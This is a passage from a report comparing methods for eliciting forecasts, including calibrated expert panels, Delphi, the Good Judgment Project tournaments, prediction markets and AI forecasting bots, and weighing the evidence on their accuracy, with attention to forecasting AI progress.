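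Published benchmark results, such as GPT-4's score on MMLU, make poor test questions because specialists remember them and everyone else can look them up. If the answers already exist, Hanea and Nane recommend that a facilitator sit with each expert, in person or by video. They also recommend using the same format for the test questions as for the client's questions, and asking at least 15 test questions when the client has up to 35, compared with the eight to ten that Cooke originally recommended.

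For AI, the hardest requirement to meet is independence between questions, because the calibration score treats each question as a separate trial. Suppose one model released in February 2027 pushes four of ten benchmark results above an expert's 95% values, with four more between the median and the 95% value and two between the 5% value and the median. The test statistic is 12.4 and the calibration score is 0.006, so the expert loses almost all weight because of what may have been a single surprise. A rival who happened to expect fast progress would then receive most of the weight. Including questions on chip sales, prices, company revenue and how many people use AI at work, and questions that resolve at different times, would reduce the risk that one event determines the weights.

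Even good test questions may not identify the people who can forecast 2032. The out-of-sample checks show that skill carries over to other test questions in the same study, usually of the same kind, but not that it carries over from three-month forecasts to five-year ones. Hanea and Nane say researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects, and cite two studies in which people who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Someone who follows model releases closely might forecast next quarter's benchmark scores very well but have no special insight into how quickly companies will reorganise their work.

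Organisers can test part of this by asking one panel questions that resolve after three months, one year and two years. If weights based on the three-month questions don't improve the one-year and two-year forecasts, there is little reason to use them for 2032. LEAP could try this without writing new questions, because it already collects quartiles and some of its questions have resolved. The only change to the formula would be to use a probability of 25% for each of the four ranges the quartiles define.

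A panel that weights its experts should also publish its equal-weight forecast. In a study of surgical procedures in Colson and Cooke's collection, weighting beat equal weights in sample but did worse out of sample for every size of training set. Colson and Cooke suggest that such a result could justify going back to equal weights.

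## Running a tournament or a market, and how accurate they have been

Organisers of Cooke's panels identify good forecasters from their answers to about ten test questions, whereas tournament organisers can use a hundred or more of the questions they want answered anyway. Most of the evidence on how to run a tournament comes from the contest that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups recruited forecasters, gave them the same questions about world events and competed to produce the most accurate combined probabilities. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, also ran randomised experiments on its own forecasters, so its researchers could check which parts of the procedure helped.

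### How the Good Judgment Project worked

New questions came out in small batches throughout each season. Each had a deadline and either a yes-or-no answer or a short list of possible answers. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 people, 83% of them men. Anyone who forecast on at least 25 questions received $150 that year and $250 the next, regardless of accuracy. Accurate forecasters earned a place on a leaderboard and a chance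 of promotion, but no prize.

In the first year the researchers randomly assigned people to no training, a module on imagining different scenarios, or a module on probability. Each module took about 45 minutes. The probability module taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see how others' forecasts were distributed, to join an online team of up to 25, or to trade in a prediction market.

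Forecasters could change their probabilities whenever they liked. Each day the site scored everyone's latest forecast on every open question, then averaged the daily Brier scores, so someone who answered once and never came back kept being scored on an old forecast. At the end of the year the project took the top 2%, five people from each of the 12 experimental groups, and put these first superforecasters into five teams of 12.

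### What training, teams and selection added

The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, on the doubled scale of 0 to 2, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
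| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters, in teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among people working alone, the training cut errors by about 8%, a good result for 45 minutes of training. It helped people in teams less. Those with training did slightly worse than those without it in the first week, and no better in the last. Some of the forecasters counted as untrained had taken the scenario module a year earlier, so the comparison probably understates the benefit.

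Teams made a bigger difference, reducing errors in the last week by a third or more. This is better evidence that discussion helps than the IDEA groups provided, because the project also had comparable people working alone. But team members also received extra training in how to explain and criticise forecasts, so discussion may not account for the whole gain.

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. If luck had put them in the top 2%, most would have slipped back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they didn't, two years in a row. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that the more accurate forecasters tended to score higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

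Selection was only part of the superforecasters' advantage. They also worked with one another and averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Daily scoring rewards such frequent updating. A client who hires past winners and asks each for a single forecast shouldn't expect the improvement in the table.

One season is too short to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones with much confidence. In *Crowd prediction systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary forecasters' rankings in consecutive seasons had a correlation of 0.38 for people who stated probabilities and 0.20 for market traders, whose earnings can depend on one large bet. Pavel Atanasov wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that a record of about 20 questions was enough to improve the combined forecast by giving better forecasters more weight.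 Establishing that any one person is well calibrated is much harder.

Most forecasters were slightly overconfident, and the worst errors were at the top of the probability scale. When people said 100%, they were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a failure to update.

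Forecasters with good habits can still score badly. In September 2011 the project asked whether a civilian would be killed in a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, roughly the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved "yes". Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

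### How far ahead the record reaches

In every group in the table, errors were much larger in the first week than in the last, partly because questions get easier as their deadlines approach. If a question asks whether something will happen by 31 December and it hasn't happened by Christmas, almost anyone can see that "no" is likely.

According to Hindustan Times, the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a more modest comparison, in which superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. The two comparisons needn't match, because the first concerns discrimination and the second overall accuracy.

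The project's record is strong evidence about forecasting politics over weeks and months, but weak evidence about any other subject or a longer period, including AI in the 2030s. The questions were mostly geopolitical, about elections, wars, leaders and treaties. In the first two years, they stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most. Over all four seasons, the median was 82 days.

### What a market price measures

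On most exchanges, traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and a trade happens when a buyer's price meets a seller's. Observers read the price of the last trade as a probability. It is the price on which the most optimistic remaining buyer and the most pessimistic remaining seller could agree, not an average of what traders believe, and several things can make it differ from the probability that a well-informed person would give.

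Thin trading can make the last traded price a misleading estimate of probability. Suppose the highest offer to buy a "yes" contract is 55 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 67 cents. The next trade may take place at either price, so the apparent probability can jump by 12 points without any news. If nobody trades for a week, that price can also be a week out of date.

The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker to deal with this. A program always offers to trade, at a price that depends on how many "yes" and "no" shares it has already sold:

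price of "yes" = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

Here *y* and *n* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares sold, and *b* sets how much trades move the price. The Good Judgment Project used a *b* of 250 and contracts that paid $100 in play money. Buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market moved the price from $50 to about $60 and cost about $55 a share on average.

In the third season, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to this automated market or to an ordinary exchange. Atanasov and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.211 for the automated market and 0.245 for the exchange, over 147 questions. The exchange trailed the automated market most on some questions with fewer than 100 traders and soon after questions opened.

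Fees and delay also make small pricing errors unprofitable to correct. Suppose a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, and the exchange charges no fee and pays no interest on stakes. The table shows the prices of "yes" at which this trader has no reason to buy "yes" or "no".

| Trader's own probability | Contract pays out in one year | Contract pays out in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67 to 71 cents | 60 to 74 cents |
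| 2% | 2 to 6 cents | 2 to 16 cents |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the trader is 98% sure that "no" will win, but a 98% chance of a dollar in four years is worth only about 84 cents today. "No" costs more than that whenever "yes" trades below 16 cents. A long-dated contract can therefore trade at 12 cents even if every trader thinks the chance is 2%. A fee would widen this range, and an exchange can narrow it by paying interest on stakes.

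People also trade for reasons other than their beliefs. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, made traders state a probability before each order. In 16% of orders, the price was worse than the trader's stated probability justified. Such orders were about twice as common when traders were reversing a position as when opening a new one, which suggests that some were accepting a worse price to lock in a profit.

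### Calibration on Polymarket, Kalshi and Metaculus

Researchers have long found that bettors pay too much for long shots and too little for favourites. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds the same pattern on Kalshi and Polymarket, and the pattern is stronger the further a market is from resolution. A week before resolution, a political contract trading at 70 cents on Kalshi had about an 83% chance of paying out.

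In Kalshi's political markets, the prices of trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the true frequencies than those of single-contract trades. The paper's estimates imply that an event priced at 70 cents happens about 81% of the time when the trade is large and 73% of the time when it is for a single contract.

The error in market prices changes with the subject and the time remaining, so the same correction won't suit every price. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on each day's highest temperature. Traders overpaid for long shots mainly when the day was still some time away. In the last 12 hours they overpaid for favourites instead, by nearly ten times as much. A correction that raised every 70-cent price to 83% would have made those late prices less accurate. The simple corrections that Qiu and Qiu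 tried produced no statistically significant gain.

*Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, a forum analysis of 7,661 markets, also found that calibration improved closer to resolution. About 2,000 of the markets had enough price history to compare calibration at 30 days, seven days and 24 hours before resolution. Thirty days is still a short horizon, and the distortion from tied-up money should be largest on contracts that last for years.

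Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so fees and delayed payouts can't distort their forecasts in the same way. But there is much less evidence on how their calibration changes with the horizon. The study of about a million questions that Tabarrok quotes pooled Metaculus with three other sites. It found good calibration overall, but errors at different horizons could have offset each other.

### Scored polls against markets

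The Good Judgment Project also tested whether a crowd forecasts more accurately by trading or by stating probabilities. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Atanasov and other members of the project, describes how the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or to a scored poll, in which forecasters give probabilities and the organisers combine them. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll. But polls of teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for miscalibration. The advantage was largest early in long-running questions. In Scientific American, Atanasov put the reduction in errors at 10% to 20%.

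That market was an ordinary exchange with play money. In the fourth season the project compared team polls with Hanson's automated market, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The table includes that result and three other comparisons. The scales and questions differ between rows, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Comparison | Market's Brier score | Poll's Brier score |
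|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters, 136 questions (Atanasov and colleagues) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters, same questions (Atanasov and colleagues) | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| Traders' prices and their own stated beliefs, 113 questions (Dana and colleagues) | 0.227 | 0.210 |
| Real-money market and public forecasting sites, about 25 events | 0.046 | 0.073 |
| Polymarket and Good Judgment, 25 central bank meetings | 0.126 | 0.102 |

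Who took part mattered more than the method. Superforecasters were about 21% more accurate than ordinary forecasters across the two systems, although the ordinary crowds were three times as large. Two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people, beat the full crowd of 430. Both groups were about equally well calibrated, but the superforecasters were more accurate because their forecasts better separated events that happened from events that didn't.

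Dana and colleagues compared each market price with what the same traders said they believed. The plain average of their beliefs scored 0.283, clearly worse than the price. After weighting and adjustment, the average scored 0.210, slightly but not significantly better than the price. Averaging the adjusted beliefs with the price also gave 0.210, but this improvement on the price alone was significant because the combination was more consistent from question to question. The traders evidently knew things that their trades had not fully conveyed. The organiser of an internal market can collect this information with little effort by asking for a probability with every order.

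Those markets all used play money, so we can't tell from them whether cash would have made traders more careful. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi (*How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*) ran a small real-money market in 2023 and 2024, starting each trader with €10. They limited contracts to about eight months so that traders wouldn't discount distant payouts too heavily. Prices overestimated the chance of events by about 10 percentage points on average, but had a better Brier score than Metaculus and Good Judgment Open on similar questions.

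About nine-tenths of that advantage comes from Argentina's 2023 presidential race, the subject of six of the 24 forecasts in their published comparison. Without those six, the scores would be 0.018 for the market and 0.022 for the forecasting sites. The market did predict Javier Milei's victory more accurately, but one such success doesn't show that real-money markets are generally better.

The comparison in the last row comes from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' work. In *Testing Polymarket's “Most Accurate” Claim*, Karvetski, who works for the company, compared their forecasts with Polymarket's on whether four central banks would raise, hold or cut interest rates. The superforecasters had the better score on 76% of days, but Karvetski gives no margin of error. The 1,756 daily forecasts covered only 25 decisions, and the same economic news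 may have influenced several of those decisions. Good Judgment also chose a subject on which its forecasters already had a strong record against financial markets. The result is a fair reply to the claim by Polymarket's chief executive that his site is the most accurate thing mankind has, but it doesn't show who would be more accurate on other subjects.

### AI systems as entrants

Since 2024 organisers have also been able to enter AI systems in tournaments. These systems use language models to search for news, look up base rates and produce a probability, often combining several models' answers. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google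 DeepMind. On questions from markets and forecasting sites, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data don't show that either was better, but they don't prove that the two were equal either. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on the institute's adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledged that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

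Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here too, but the project's own experiments support the objection. Teams had much lower errors than people working alone, and superforecasters revised their forecasts constantly. The 2024 baseline therefore probably understates what a superforecaster team can do. Only a live contest can show how such a team would compare with the AI systems of 2026.

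Good Judgment also asks whether the systems are forecasting at all or mostly copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price on some questions, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by repeating the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

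In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, humans took the first two places and an AI system from Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the summer Cup, AI systems came first, second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner, Jeffrey Liang, built his system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

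The Cup isn't a strict test of humans against machines. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and it rewards being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which suits a program that can check every question daily. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

Metaculus' separate test pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the bots lost. Wilson gives the bots' scores for six rounds:

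| Round | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result, published on 1 December 2026, had a p-value of 0.935. In February, Metaculus had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027, but on these questions the two already perform about equally. The choice of AI system still matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points a question. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

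Some AI forecasters have also made money. Hindustan Times reports that the startup FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what a typical system would earn.

All of these contests cover a few months at most. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks that people still have an edge over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test that. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, an organiser can enter several AI systems alongside a human panel and score them all by the same rules. The organiser should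 record whether each system could see market prices. Otherwise, a client may mistake a copied market price for independent confirmation.

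## Comparing expert panels with markets and tournaments on the same questions

Very few researchers have tested Delphi panels against markets, or superforecasters against domain experts, as carefully as the Good Judgment Project tested polls against markets. In a fair test, both groups answer the same questions on the same dates with the same information, and researchers combine each group's answers in the same way.

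Comparing methods on different questions can mislead even when the questions come from similar sources. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, small discussion groups predicted whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, and they were correct for 84% of 25 findings. Markets had correctly predicted the results for 71% to 86% of the findings in the projects that supplied those 25. But some of those projects included weaker repeat experiments, whose results are harder to predict, so the figures can't show which method was better.

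The rule for combining answers can matter as much as who gives them. Suppose ten people each give an event a 70% chance, so their average is also 70%. Analysts often push such averages towards 0% or 100% because they assume each person has only part of the evidence. Squaring the odds, for example, would turn 70% into about 84%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.02, although nobody has changed their forecast. If a study adjusted a tournament's forecasts this way but not a panel's, the tournament could score better because of the formula rather than the skill of its forecasters.

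### Four methods on ten almanac questions

The most direct comparison of Delphi with markets is a laboratory experiment that Graefe and Armstrong (2010) report in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, 11 for each of the four methods. Nearly all the groups had four to six members, and each session lasted an hour.

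The groups estimated ten percentages from an almanac. Each question included an older figure as a starting point. For example, the groups were given the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 1900, 4.1%, and had to estimate the share in 2000. The correct answer was 12.4%.

| Method | What each group did | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answered alone on computers, saw everyone's figures and comments, then answered again; the median counted | 5.62 |
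| Nominal group | Answered alone, talked around a table, then answered alone again; the median counted | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | Traded play-money contracts with an automated market maker; the last price counted | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | Talked around a table and agreed on a figure | 7.21 |

The overall differences were not statistically significant. Seven of the 30 comparisons with meetings on individual questions were significant: Delphi did better twice, nominal groups did better once and worse once, and markets did worse three times. Chance would typically produce one or two significant results, so the methods probably do differ on some questions. Delphi was the only method that significantly improved on the plain average of its members' first answers.

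The result surprised the eight specialists whom Graefe and Armstrong had asked to rank the methods before the experiment. Most of them had experience with prediction markets. Their combined ranking put markets second, and none of them expected meetings to beat any of the other three methods.

The rewards may have put the markets at a disadvantage. Members of the most accurate meetings, nominal groups and Delphi panels shared a prize, so they gained by helping one another. Traders competed within their own group for prizes of $6, $5 and $4. They also had no way to explain a trade, and they rated their method the hardest to use.

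Almanac questions can test how well a method combines what people already half know, but not how well it handles news, where a market that stays open for months should have an advantage over a panel that meets twice. The students also had much the same general knowledge, whereas a panel on AI might include a chip engineer, an economist and someone who buys software for hospitals, who would each know different things. Graefe and Armstrong expected the structured methods to gain more in such cases, and meetings to do worse in real organisations, where junior staff may defer to their managers. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that Delphi is a safe choice for a handful of people with an hour available, but weak evidence about a year-long forecast of AI progress.

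### A market that paid out on the Delphi panel's answers

Graefe (2009), in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, also ran a field experiment on long-range questions and concluded that markets performed as well as Delphi. The experiment did not compare either method's forecasts with outcomes, so it does not show that the two were equally accurate.

In 2007 a European foresight project ran an online Delphi study asking experts when 36 developments in digital media would occur. It invited 1,111 people, and 288 started the questionnaire. Graefe chose five of the developments, such as electronic copies making up more than 20% of book purchases, and opened two markets on them. Eighteen experts traded in one and 20 first-year students in the other. For each development, traders could buy contracts on "up to 2010", "2011–2020", "later" and "never".

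Settling the contracts on actual outcomes would have taken decades, so they paid out according to the Delphi results. If 25% of the Delphi respondents had chosen "up to 2010", that contract was worth 25. The best three traders in each market won €200, €100 and €50. Traders were therefore betting on what the Delphi respondents would say, and those who thought the respondents were wrong had no financial reason to trade on that view.

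Prices in both markets had a rank correlation of 0.6 with the Delphi figures. Some of this moderate correlation may arise because respondents in most long-range studies favour dates five to 15 years away. Anyone who guessed that "2011–2020" would be the most popular answer could have produced part of the correlation without knowing anything about electronic books. The two sets of numbers also measured different things. Each Delphi respondent picked a single period, so the Delphi figures were shares of respondents, not probabilities.

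The experiment shows that an organiser can run a market on distant questions by paying traders according to a panel's answers. It can't show how the two methods compare in accuracy. Two of the four periods have since ended, so someone could now score at least part of both forecasts.

### Predicting which studies will replicate

Replication projects, which repeat published studies to check their results, provide better evidence because they settle dozens of similar questions with outside facts.

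*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) used 100 claims from early pandemic research. Groups following the IDEA protocol estimated the chance that each claim would replicate, before and after discussion. A separate team ran a prediction market and paid surveys on the same claims. Researchers then ran 29 replications with large enough samples, of which 19 succeeded. In the table, a forecast of 50% or more counts as a prediction of success.

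| Forecast | Share of claims predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Experienced IDEA groups, after discussion | 64% |
| Beginner IDEA groups, after discussion | 66% |
| Final market price | 69% |
| Plain average of the surveys | 72% |
| Market's starting price, calculated from the original studies' p-values | 76% |
| "Every claim will replicate" | 66% |

The market and the average survey differed by only one claim out of 29. The IDEA groups did no better than someone who expected every claim to replicate, though nobody could have known beforehand that so many would. The market's final prices classified two fewer claims correctly than its starting prices, which were based only on the strength of the original statistical results. Discussion lowered the experienced groups' accuracy from 69% to 64% and raised the beginners' from 59% to 66%. None of these differences is large enough to justify choosing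 one method over another, and the two teams recruited different people.

Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, report on the same two approaches across 3,000 papers, 37 of which had high-powered replications. Both approaches typically scored 0.76 for discrimination, meaning that when a finding that replicated was paired with one that didn't, the one that replicated had received the higher forecast 76% of the time. The markets and surveys classified 68% to 76% of the findings correctly, depending on how the teams combined the answers, with a middle value of 73%. The discussion groups classified 59% to 78% correctly, with a middle value of 68%, so the range for markets and surveys falls entirely within the range for discussion groups.

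A gap of five percentage points on 37 findings is about two findings. If two methods disagreed on 15% of findings, a study would need roughly 470 findings to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. The studies so far rule out a very large difference between discussion groups and markets on this kind of question, but not a modest one.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys and markets using only researchers who took part in both. Across 103 findings, the market correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate 73% of the time, compared with 66% for the average survey answer. Participants traded after answering the survey, so they had already thought about each finding once. Both methods overestimated the replication rate, predicting just over 60% when about half of the findings replicated.

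Both methods can also fail on the same questions. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, researchers forecast whether 22 hypotheses would hold when established theories were tested with new experimental designs, and neither the market nor the survey predicted well. Marcoci and colleagues put the accuracy of both at 50%. Many questions about advanced AI also depend on how far an established pattern will extend to something new, so switching methods may not improve a weak forecast.

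### The practical case for Delphi

In 2007, Green and colleagues recommended Delphi over markets for most purposes, while acknowledging that nobody had yet compared their accuracy. Their reasons were mainly practical. Experts can answer a direct question more easily than they can turn a belief into a trade, and some complex questions are very hard to write as contracts. Delphi also works with a small panel, while traders in a market that small may have little reason to trade.

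Confidentiality is another reason to use a panel instead of a market. A company may want to know whether its main AI product will fail, but a low price on an internal market could discourage staff. Betting on some subjects also looks indecent. The US defence research agency DARPA cancelled a planned market on events such as terrorist attacks one day after announcing it. A panel could have considered the same questions without anyone profiting from an attack.

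Finally, Delphi leaves a written record of reasons. Panellists can learn from one another and avoid searching for the same facts, and clients who distrust a bare number can read the arguments behind it. In a market, a trader who finds important evidence has reason to keep it secret until they have traded on it.

Graefe sets out the case for markets. Traders profit only by disagreeing with the current price, so they have less reason than Delphi panellists to conform. A market can run for months, with its price changing as news arrives. People with relevant knowledge can join without an organiser having to find them.

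Green and colleagues argue in favour of Delphi that an administrator can resist manipulation by choosing panellists likely to be honest and excluding extreme answers. But this gives the administrator considerable power over the result, and an AI company running its own panel might judge pessimistic answers extreme and exclude them. An outside organiser who fixes the rules for selecting panellists and combining their answers in advance would reduce this risk.

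No experiment has found a clear difference in accuracy, so it is reasonable to choose based on these practical considerations when the group is small or the question is confidential. They aren't enough to settle the choice for a public question with many willing forecasters, because a scored poll is also easy to answer and can collect reasons. Green and colleagues warn against using Delphi to predict negotiations and other conflicts, which unaided experts forecast badly. A panel on whether the US and China will sign an AI treaty would have this problem whatever procedure it used.

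### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. It comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who cited a participant in the IARPA project. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, quote Ignatius as writing that "the top forecasters" had done about 30% better than the average for analysts.

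People who repeat the claim usually cite a later, unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed the contest, and colleagues. It found that the Good Judgment Project's error was 34.7% lower than that of a play-money prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies, on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. But fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column appeared, so Ignatius must have relied at least partly on something else, though Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler don't know what.

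The study compared prices in the analysts' market with forecasts from the project's most accurate formula, not with the forecasts of superforecasters alone. The formula combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, weighted them by each person's record and psychological test results, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%.

IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb, reports that in a fairer comparison the amateurs' advantage fell to 10% and was not statistically significant. Arb's earlier review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), identifies the like-for-like test as the project's own prediction market against the analysts' market. It also reports that the plain average of the project's forecasters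 was notably worse than the analysts' market. On the same questions, the amateurs could therefore do much better, slightly better or worse than the analysts, depending on how the researchers combined the amateurs' forecasts.

The formula was chosen after the results were known, which can exaggerate an advantage, although several of the project's other formulas came within 2% of it. The formula was an achievement, and an agency could have used it to combine its own analysts' forecasts. Nobody knows how accurate those combined forecasts would have been, because the analysts were trading instead of stating probabilities.

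The 10% figure doesn't measure superforecasters either, because the project had no market for them until the following year. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that this later market performed about as well as the project's best formula, which they take as indirect support for the superforecasters. But their argument combines comparisons from different years, and finding no difference in the second doesn't prove that the two methods were equally accurate.

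It is also unclear how many of the analysts were experts on the questions they answered. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl points out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. The analysts may also have had less time for the questions than the project's paid volunteers.

Comparing forecasters with the analysts' written reports is harder still, because reports tend to use words such as "likely" instead of numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had five other analysts read the reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. By that measure, the intelligence agencies' market was significantly more accurate than the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, disputed the conclusion. The five readers' own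 forecasts had ranged from good to very poor. The accuracy of the probabilities they took from the reports followed the accuracy of their own forecasts almost exactly, so the study may have measured the readers' forecasting skill as much as the reports' accuracy.

### Superforecasters against domain experts in general

technicalities and colleagues searched for every study that compared experienced forecasters with experts, and found few. Some had too few experts to produce a good combined forecast, and in others the experts had aims besides accuracy. Even the classic evidence was less relevant than they remembered. Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* is famous for showing that specialists forecast no better than "dilettantes", but the dilettantes in its main experiment were experts with doctorates working outside their own field. Undergraduates did far worse than either.

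The best evidence in favor of forecasters comes from infectious disease. In a project with 217 forecasting problems, experienced forecasters as a group were about 3% more accurate than the experts. This unpublished analysis is the only study to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, according to a review by technicalities and colleagues. The best performers were experts who also had forecasting experience. All the experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they were probably better at it than typical specialists, and IFP notes that this could understate the forecasters' advantage. The published study rated highest in the review found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally.

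Metaculus users also beat a panel of experts at predicting US COVID-19 cases and deaths. But US intelligence agencies did better on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, calling the risk "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Metaculus users didn't put the chance of an invasion above 50% until mid-February 2022, and on 18 February they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. The agencies had secret information, though, so their success shows little about whether experts are better than forecasters at judging the same evidence.

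IFP suspects that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in probability, though this is a judgement based on scattered studies rather than a measured average. The more useful argument may be that forecasters with public records are easier to choose between. A ministry that can't tell which expert forecasts best might have to compare one of the best forecasters with an average expert.

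Specialist knowledge may help more in forecasting AI than in forecasting politics, since someone predicting the effect of a new training method has to understand it. In 2022, technicalities and colleagues suggested recruiting capable machine-learning specialists who enjoy forecasting, but were only 40% confident in the idea. Marcoci and colleagues found no benefit from a different kind of expertise, knowledge of statistics and research methods. Their experienced participants had much more of it than the beginners, who were mostly undergraduates, but were no better at predicting whether findings would replicate.

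### Results so far and missing comparisons

| Comparison | Questions | Who did better | How sure is the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, nominal groups, markets and meetings (Graefe and Armstrong) | 10 almanac percentages | Delphi had the smallest error | Weak; overall differences not significant |
| Delphi and two markets (Graefe) | 5 long-range developments in digital media | Unknown | No evidence on accuracy; the markets paid out on the Delphi answers |
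| IDEA groups and a market (Marcoci and colleagues) | 29 replications | Market, by about one claim | Very weak; different people |
| Discussion groups, and markets with surveys (Mody and colleagues) | 37 replications | About equal | Fair evidence against a very large difference |
| Good Judgment Project's best formula and the analysts' market (Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler) | 139 world events | The project, by 35% | Large gap, but different ways of combining forecasts |
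| Amateurs' market and the analysts' market (IFP) | World events from the same study | Amateurs, by 10% | Not significant |
| Experienced forecasters and health experts (IFP) | 217 infectious disease problems | Forecasters, by 3% | Weak; unpublished, and the experts were volunteers |

Nobody has published a test that randomly assigns AI specialists to a Delphi panel, a scored poll or a market and then checks their forecasts of AI progress against events. Nor has anyone compared Delphi with markets on forecasts several years ahead and scored both against what happened. The XPT and LEAP compare experts with superforecasters on the same AI questions, but they don't compare Delphi with markets.

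There is also no direct test that compares superforecasters with intelligence analysts and combines both groups' forecasts in the same way. IFP found too little evidence to say whether the best forecasters beat the best experts. To find out, organisers would have to score many specialists on one set of questions, then test the most accurate against superforecasters on a new set.

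## How expert surveys and panels have done on AI progress

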